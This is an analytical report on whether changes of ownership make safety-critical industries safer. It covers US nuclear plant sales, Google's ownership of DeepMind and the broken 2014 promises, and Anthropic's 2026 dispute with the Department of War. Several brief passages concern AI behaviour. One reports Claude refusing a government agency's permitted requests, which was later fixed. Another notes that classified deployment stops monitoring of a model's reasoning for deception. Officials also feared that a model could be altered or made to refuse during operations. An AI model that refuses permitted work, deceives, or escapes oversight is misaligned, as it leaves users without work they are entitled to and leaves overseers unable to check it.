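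Hausman used four measures of safety: initiating events (sudden unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction), fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors were running for more hours and so had more opportunities for something to go wrong. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but they held up under several versions of the analysis. Hausman's explanation is that operating safely was also profitable, since a malfunction could shut a reactor down for months and cost its owner a lot of money.

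Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019) challenged part of this in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. When they corrected what they considered errors of data and method in the work on initiating events, the improvement became much smaller and less significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*, in the same issue of the journal. Because the effect depends on two years, it is safer not to count on the sales having made reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai also did not find the decline in safety that opponents of the sales had predicted.

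The sales and mergers happened at about the same time, so Davis and Wolfram's 10% figure describes their combined effect. A company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one plant to the others. In 1993, Richard Lester and Mark McCabe attributed French reactors' greater reliability at the time partly to France's national monopoly and standard designs, which made it easier to apply lessons from one plant at another. But American reactors later overtook French ones, and Benson reports that from 2009 to 2018 they were available 92% of the time, compared with 73% for French reactors.

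Availability is a poor measure of safety, since it also falls when a cautious operator stops a reactor for an inspection. Still, the reversal makes it hard to attribute France's earlier lead to the monopoly itself. Benson extended Davis and Wolfram's analysis to nearly all the world's nuclear plants and found clear gains from restructuring only in the United States and Canada.

Some of the gains elsewhere came without a change of ownership. Several Indian states moved their coal-fired plants into autonomous companies that the states still owned, which gave the people running the plants more freedom and clearer accounts. Forced outages fell by 25%, according to research that Benson summarises.

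### What the figures leave out

Hausman warns that researchers cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and can only presume that small incidents are a guide to it. As a rough illustration, if a reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down each year, fifty reactors would have about a 95% chance of running for ten years without a meltdown. If selling them doubled the annual risk, the chance would still be about 90%. A record without meltdowns would therefore be weak evidence about whether the sales had made the reactors less safe.

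Counts of reported incidents can also mislead. French plant managers must declare departures from safety rules to the national authority, but *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring* points out that a manager whose pay depends on performance may prefer not to report them. Bizet (2017) used an event that changed how closely local bodies monitored French plants, and found that closer monitoring made managers report more faithfully but did not make them take more care. A plant that reports more incidents than its neighbour may therefore be reporting more honestly. Hausman's main measure is less open to this problem, because a sudden reactor shutdown is detectable on the grid.

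For AI, the most important limit is that the sales took place under a regulator that could shut a plant down. Hausman's explanation depends on this, and she says the result might not hold under weaker rules. The owners of reactors are not liable for the full cost of a catastrophe, so profit alone would not make them careful enough. Other evidence suggests that the intensity of checking matters too:

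- *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that went through longer reviews before getting an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. Reviews also tended to take longer where state governments took part, though neither link proves a cause.
- Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that less experienced NRC inspectors tend to get the plants farthest from the regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's scores in emergency training, but by only 0.3 percentage points.

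The industry also inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit body that plant owners support. Wolak and Taylor attribute part of the industry's success in managing risk to the institute. Rival companies can thus cooperate on safety without merging. But Wolak and Taylor also think competition has created new conflicts between safety and profit, and that the NRC's rules may have to change to deal with them.

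As part of its current overhaul, the NRC published a proposal on 1 July 2026 that covers licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). Some of the old rules may well have been wasteful. But if the NRC becomes less willing to stop a plant, the good safety record after the sales will be a less reliable guide to what private owners do next.

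AI companies have no equivalent of the NRC. A reactor owner who neglects safety risks an expensive shutdown, but OpenAI could sell Astra after its outside testers had declined to call it safe. Selling or merging AI companies would therefore not give the new owners the incentive Hausman describes unless a government first created a regulator with the power to stop them.

A single programme's safety record would also be harder to judge. Hausman could estimate the effect of the sales because about half of the reactors stayed with their old owners. If a government merged all its frontier developers at once, there would be no comparison group, and a fall in reported incidents could result from better safety, less reporting or a change in the models.

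Hausman also warns that owners who expect to close a plant may put off repairs because they have no future profits to protect, so the regulator matters more than usual. Managers of an AI company waiting for a merger would similarly have little reason to spend money on safety tests that the new owner might discard.

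## DeepMind under Google's ownership

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI start-up, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and DeepMind's founders obtained promises about safety as part of the sale. No other leading AI laboratory has a record of promises after a merger as long as DeepMind's, which covers almost thirteen years. Both parties were private-sector companies, so this is evidence about mergers more than about nationalisation, although a government later became an important customer.

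### The promises of 2014

Neither company has published the terms. Leaks, interviews and later press reports describe three promises:

1. Google would set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. The public learned of this from a leak to a news site, The Information. Hustad, in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, reported it at the time, and senior DeepMind staff later confirmed it.
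2. Google would never put the technology to military use. TIME described this in 2024 as a ban on "military or surveillance purposes", while TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* has "military or weapons purposes".
3. Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. According to 9to5Google, which drew on a profile in 1843 magazine, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build.

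DeepMind seems to have given up money for these promises. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, early investor Jaan Tallinn says that Google's offer was not the highest, as far as he knew, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the ethics board. Tallinn did not take part in the negotiations.

The ethics board did very little. The Guardian asked about it repeatedly for three years and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said the board was "progressing very well" and that its main purpose for now was to educate its members. TIME later reported that it had met only once before Google's company-wide AI Principles replaced it.

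The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the board's slow start, arguing that because it would deal with long-term issues, doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. His argument was reasonable while AGI looked remote. But the companies never named the members, so outsiders could not tell that the board had stopped meeting. Secrecy had similarly weakened Britain's veto over the atomic bomb.

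### The attempt to regain independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and one idea was to use a legal form common among non-profit groups. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over and that an ethics board consisting mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Tallinn had understood the original promise to be a neutral board.

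DeepMind had little bargaining power. It was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology.

Hassabis later said he had changed his mind about formal safeguards. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher, quotes him from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*: "even if you have a governance board, it probably wouldn't do the right thing" under pressure. Hassabis also thought a safety charter would not work, because people would draw its lines years in advance and in the wrong places. He decided instead to earn Google's trust and have a say when a safety question came up.

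Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, replies that someone taking part in the company's decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. He adds that Hassabis came to prefer personal influence only after Google had refused him the alternative. Hassabis's doubts about boards have some support, since OpenAI's board lost its fight with Sam Altman in 2023. But personal influence lasts only as long as the person's position, and in August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

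### Patients' records

The case of DeepMind Health is easier to follow because DeepMind made its promises in public. In 2015 DeepMind agreed with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to build Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have a dangerous kidney injury. New Scientist revealed in 2016 that the agreement gave DeepMind access to the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney problem. DeepMind promised never to link the records to Google accounts, products or services.

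DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers, including the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to The Guardian, co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said the members would be unpaid and "free to speak publicly about what we're doing". The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish its findings annually.

In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by handing over the records. The ruling concerned the hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, but DeepMind admitted it had underestimated how complex the rules were. A year later the panel's second report asked DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its independence from Alphabet.

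Five months after that report, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google's new health division. It said a panel designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global product, and the panel ended. Critics said moving the team broke the promise about Google, because the people handling the records would now work there. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and would decide how anyone used it. Most of the hospitals signed new contracts with Google in 2019, but one, in Yeovil, chose not to. Google stopped supporting Streams in 2021.

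No evidence has emerged that Google linked the records to its users' accounts, so it may well have kept the promise literally. The hospitals kept legal control of the data after the move, and Yeovil used that control. The panel had no such protection, because DeepMind had created it and could disband it.

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes Google as trying not to fall behind and hoping the merger would "significantly accelerate" its progress. Hassabis ran the combined unit, gained influence over all of Google's AI, and became responsible for Gemini, the model family Google was building to compete with OpenAI's.

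Safety research also gained from this. In May 2024 the unit published its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, for example through hacking or biological weapons. The company tests its models and, if one is approaching a level, plans tighter security or limits on release. An independent DeepMind could have written a similar policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had, but it would not have applied to Google's products.

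The researchers also had computing power that few others could afford. To build Gemma Scope, a set of tools released in 2024 for studying what happens inside a model, they used about 15% as much computing power as Google had used to train one of the models they studied. DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team said in 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Google has not published what share of its computing power goes to safety research, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety research grew faster than the rest of the company's AI work.

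The race also affected Google's safety reports. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on major new models, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 they promised to be open about how they applied their safety frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said full documentation would follow. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied.

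Independent companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and xAI published the model card for Grok 4 several weeks after releasing it. Competition therefore explains Google's late reports better than its purchase of DeepMind does.

### From no military use to no weapons

Google gradually weakened the 2014 ban on military work. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms.

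The principles were public and covered the whole company, which made them stronger than a private promise to one laboratory. But they allowed sales to armed forces for other purposes. Google's cloud division sold services that included DeepMind's AI to several governments, including Israel's under a contract called Project Nimbus. "I do think this isn't really our decision any more," a DeepMind employee told TIME in April 2024.

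The next month nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter about military contracts. They asked the leadership to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, end military customers' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent them from regaining it. At a staff meeting in June, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, responded that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms. By August Google had done none of the three things. Workers also said that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did with its services, so it could hardly have enforced those terms.

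In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). He told Axios that the company's values had not changed (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). In his interview with TIME he argued that Google had to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and democratic values might not win, but that it would still act only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

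Turner objects that a promise to weigh benefits against harms is not a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis is right that the 2018 version already included the weighing test, but it also listed some cases that Google would not weigh, and he helped to remove that list. His argument about democracies is a serious reason to change a policy, but it also means that the policy could not bind Google in the circumstances people had wanted it for.

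### The classified contract

Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it gave a lack of resources as its official reason. Turner, citing Bloomberg's report, takes this as evidence that the review could stop some projects.

By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. About 250 DeepMind and Google Research staff petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner, who organised the petition, then wrote a 25-page plan with lawyers' advice. It set two limits:

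- Google's AI would not select and attack targets without human control over each use of force.
- Nobody would use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation.

Under Turner's plan, seven senior employees reporting to the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule them, but all AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who referred it to two policy officials. Turner says they never gave him an assessment. His account is one-sided, and he says that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations. He had also built the plan around Dean, and could not have foreseen that Dean would leave in August to start a company in which Google is investing.

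Google signed its classified contract in late April. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the key terms, under which Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this is not the ban that some press reports described, because "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. He adds that Google appears obliged to remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful purpose.

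The contract may also weaken a safety method unrelated to weapons policy. Google's safety framework includes monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Classified networks are isolated from Google's own, so Google's staff cannot do the monitoring there, and Turner doubts that the Pentagon has people trained to do it. He infers this from how such networks usually work. If he is right, any developer that sells models for classified use faces the same problem, whoever owns it.

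### How the staff responded

More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors or vice-presidents, had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Managers had told staff to trust them. Google did not announce the deal internally, and employees learned of it from news stories colleagues shared. Afterwards the company said it was "proud" to support national security, as Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reports.

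On 5 May DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognise two unions. The press reported that workers had voted to unionise, but a company spokesperson said there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (2026). Both statements can be true because the people who voted already belonged to one of the unions, as Fortune (2026) explains. The workers wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Google had promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board twelve years earlier.

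Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on such disputes. The committee could order a ballot covering about 1,000 staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union officer who accused managers of treating the request as box-ticking. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and has also listened to opponents of the union. A recognised union would have a legal right to bargain over pay and hours, but Google would not have to negotiate about its customers.

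Other objectors left. Turner resigned over the contract without another job to go to. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) gives her reasons at length. The BBC found several more who had left or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Like Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, they could all explain their reasons publicly because the work they knew about was not classified.

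### Merger or competition

The ethics board stopped meeting, the health panel ended and the talks on independence failed before ChatGPT set off the present race. Google had commercial reasons for wanting control, but it was not yet trying to catch up with a rival laboratory, so these losses were mostly effects of the merger rather than the race. The founders had given up their power to refuse in return for promises that only Google could keep, and Google later found those promises inconvenient.

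The military ban is a harder case. OpenAI dropped its own general ban on military use in January 2024, and both it and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Among the leading American developers, only Anthropic refused. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause that February, so independence does not protect every commitment. But its managers could refuse the Pentagon, while DeepMind's could not make that decision for Google. An independent DeepMind might also have signed, since Hassabis now favours working with governments and the company would have needed the money.

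In 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body within the US government that would bind every frontier developer, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. It would be similar to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. It could penalise any developer that published its safety reports late, but would do less to enforce a promise about military use, because the government would be both supervising the developers and buying from them.

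The merger also helped create the competition that later pressured DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December, partly because they feared what Google would do with DeepMind. Google had promised to use the technology responsibly, but this did not reassure its future rivals, who could not see the ethics board.

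## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War in 2026

Google owned DeepMind, so it could sign a classified contract over the objections of DeepMind's staff, but Anthropic had no parent company to sign for it. In the winter of 2025–26 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of its AI, and Anthropic refused. The government then tried to cut it off from federal business. Judges in San Francisco and Washington have disagreed about whether that was legal.

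### The contract and its two limits

Anthropic had willingly supplied the US military before the dispute. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of the San Francisco case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of War used a special version called Claude Gov. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

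Claude Gov customers agreed to a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive hacking, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without human control. The department worked under both limits for about two years.

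Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage restrictions. It could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down the model after delivery. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them. Turner could only infer the same about Google's models, whereas the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence. If an officer had used Claude in a way the policy banned, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company.

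In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department said Anthropic would first have to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memo giving officials 180 days to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

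Such a clause lets the department do anything with a model that the law does not forbid, and the department's own lawyers are usually the first to judge what the law forbids. The clause therefore protects the public only as well as existing law does. Amodei thought this protection was inadequate for surveillance. He argued in emails to the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not considered when they wrote the law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

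A better model might resolve the objection about reliability, but only new legislation would resolve the one about surveillance.

### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners and other agencies, or use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

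The threats to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act are hard to reconcile, because a government removes supply chain risks from its systems but uses the Act to obtain essential goods. The department could have replied that Claude was valuable without Anthropic's limits and dangerous with them, but Hegseth did not tell Amodei that the model was unsafe or insecure.

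Anthropic's new scaling policy, which dropped the old promise to pause, took effect on the day of the meeting. The company was giving up one well-known commitment while risking its government business to keep two others, its limits on military use. It may have treated them differently partly because keeping the promise to pause could have made it fall behind the leading developers, while keeping the military limits would lose it some customers. Anthropic gave other reasons for changing the policy.

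On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the department and other heavy users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blocked Claude.

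### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court has ruled on whether he could. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that this would depend on exactly what the government demanded. He wrote before the deadline expired and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

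The government had already used the Act on AI companies in 2023, when President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training and safety tests. The government has since rescinded that order. Hegseth was probably threatening to use the much stronger powers in Title I of the Act. The Pentagon regularly uses one of these, the power to have government orders filled first, including orders for software. That power could certainly have given the military priority access to the same Claude that other customers buy.

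Besides making companies accept contracts, the president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Officials used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The government has seldom used it otherwise, and its limits are unclear, especially on whether the Act lets the president require a company to supply something it does not already make.

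If the government had demanded Claude without the contractual limits, its lawyers could have argued that it was asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of what it sold, and that it offered no customer Claude without them. The regulations normally let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. Charlie Bullock, the researcher who later analysed Google's contract, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad power to allocate services arguably favoured the government.

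The government would have had a weaker case if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague laws. Rozenshtein compares such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests because Congress had not given the government that authority, though the FBI was relying on a much weaker law. Anthropic might also have argued that retraining would violate its First Amendment right to free speech by forcing it to express values it rejects, but the law on this is unsettled.

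On this analysis, a promise written into a contract is easier for the state to override than one built into the model. Anthropic's two limits were in the contract, so Hegseth's threat was aimed at what was probably the company's weakest legal position. Even so, the outcome of a lawsuit would have been uncertain, and Anthropic would probably have had to supply Claude under protest while it went to court, because refusing an order under the Act is a crime. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made the company give in, but Anthropic did not give in.

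### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two procurement laws with similar wording. Anthropic sued over both on 9 March, in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
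| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on them fully in August. She called them "illegal and baseless". The department's only written justification was a four-page memo dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote it. He is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

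The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had behaved in the press. Lin held that 10 U.S.C. 3252 is about covert sabotage by hostile actors, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had acted without giving the company a chance to respond. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, she said the department's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have cleared up. The government's lawyers conceded that no law had allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

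Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin thought a department that feared sabotage would not have sent that email. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

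The Washington judges rejected the claim of retaliation, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They noted that it had tolerated years of the company's public advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. The refusal and the public criticism came within days of each other, so neither court could clearly tell which had prompted the department's action. The Washington judges' explanation fits the department's decision to remove Claude from its own systems, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The department did not need that for its own purchasing, so punishment is the more likely motive.

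### How a refusal came to count as manipulation

In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges wrote that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would mean judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

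Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their argument depends on how they read "otherwise manipulate" in 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic said the phrase covers only hostile acts, because Congress listed it after sabotage and malicious changes. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the company's later petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier's motives do not matter.

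Katsas then applied the definition to Claude. Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain tasks, which affects how the product works. In the majority's view, the company had therefore manipulated Claude's design and operation, even if it did so openly and for good reasons. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once.

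The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also gave weight to the past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The refusal that the government cited repeatedly in the San Francisco case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not the military. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

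The dispute was over contractual limits that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, but the majority's explanation of the legal risk relied on refusals that the company had trained into the model. A developer that wants a promise to survive a government order has a reason to build it into the model, because the Defense Production Act probably reaches trained behaviour less easily than contract terms. After this ruling, doing so also gives the government a legal ground for excluding the developer.

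All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, all of them therefore manipulate their products, so the department can choose which of them to call a risk. The National Law Review carries a similar warning for ordinary software companies. A supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access to a product, and one that can send updates could manipulate the product.

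Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have read "otherwise manipulate" in line with the words around it, so that it covered only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms it disliked, even if the terms were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith. Under her reading, "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit what the law covers, which they hardly do under the majority's. The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one says "an adversary", which suggests that Congress wanted a wider law, but a law can cover more people without covering harmless acts.

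Kevin Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He thinks the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements about the law point to a different kind of threat.

### Since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or en banc (before the full court). The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. It also says that Hegseth skipped the law's notice and reply procedures, an omission the majority had excused on the grounds that following them would not have changed his decision. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials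 Back Anthropic*.

In the latest known step in the case, the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court has not announced whether it will rehear the case, and there are no reports of an appeal to the Supreme Court or of a settlement. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

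For now, the government has lost its wider ban but can still keep Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Lin's ruling does not affect the Washington ruling because the two concern different laws.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his reason, that Anthropic's terms prevented the military from using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. These limits are much wider than the two in the court record, and Michael did not explain the difference.

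### Who should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The Washington majority agreed that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks.

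Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, puts the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government.

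In a sworn declaration, Michael gave an example that supports Thayer's worry. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Commanders could not reasonably depend on such a call during an attack. A policy with exceptions that only the company can grant gives it a small role in operations, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role beyond its usage policy.

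NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers also told Lin AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They feared that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a future model. The fear is sensible, but it applies to any supplier, so it is a weak reason to exclude only one. The department already tests each new version of Claude before using it, and it produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate or that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

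Anthropic replied to the argument from democracy that it was declining to supply its product for two uses, not trying to run the military. It had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth had said there were plenty of other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could not have stopped the department from doing anything lawful for long. The company was also making a technical claim about what its product could safely do, which no more usurps the authority of generals than an aircraft manufacturer does by stating a maximum altitude.

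That comparison does not work for surveillance. Claude might be very good at sorting through Americans' data, and Amodei's main objection was that this would threaten their rights. This was a political judgement by the company. But the elected officials with the best claim to make it are in Congress, which has not set substantive rules for military AI. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set such rules. The "any lawful use" clause leaves the question to a department that benefits from the gaps in the law.

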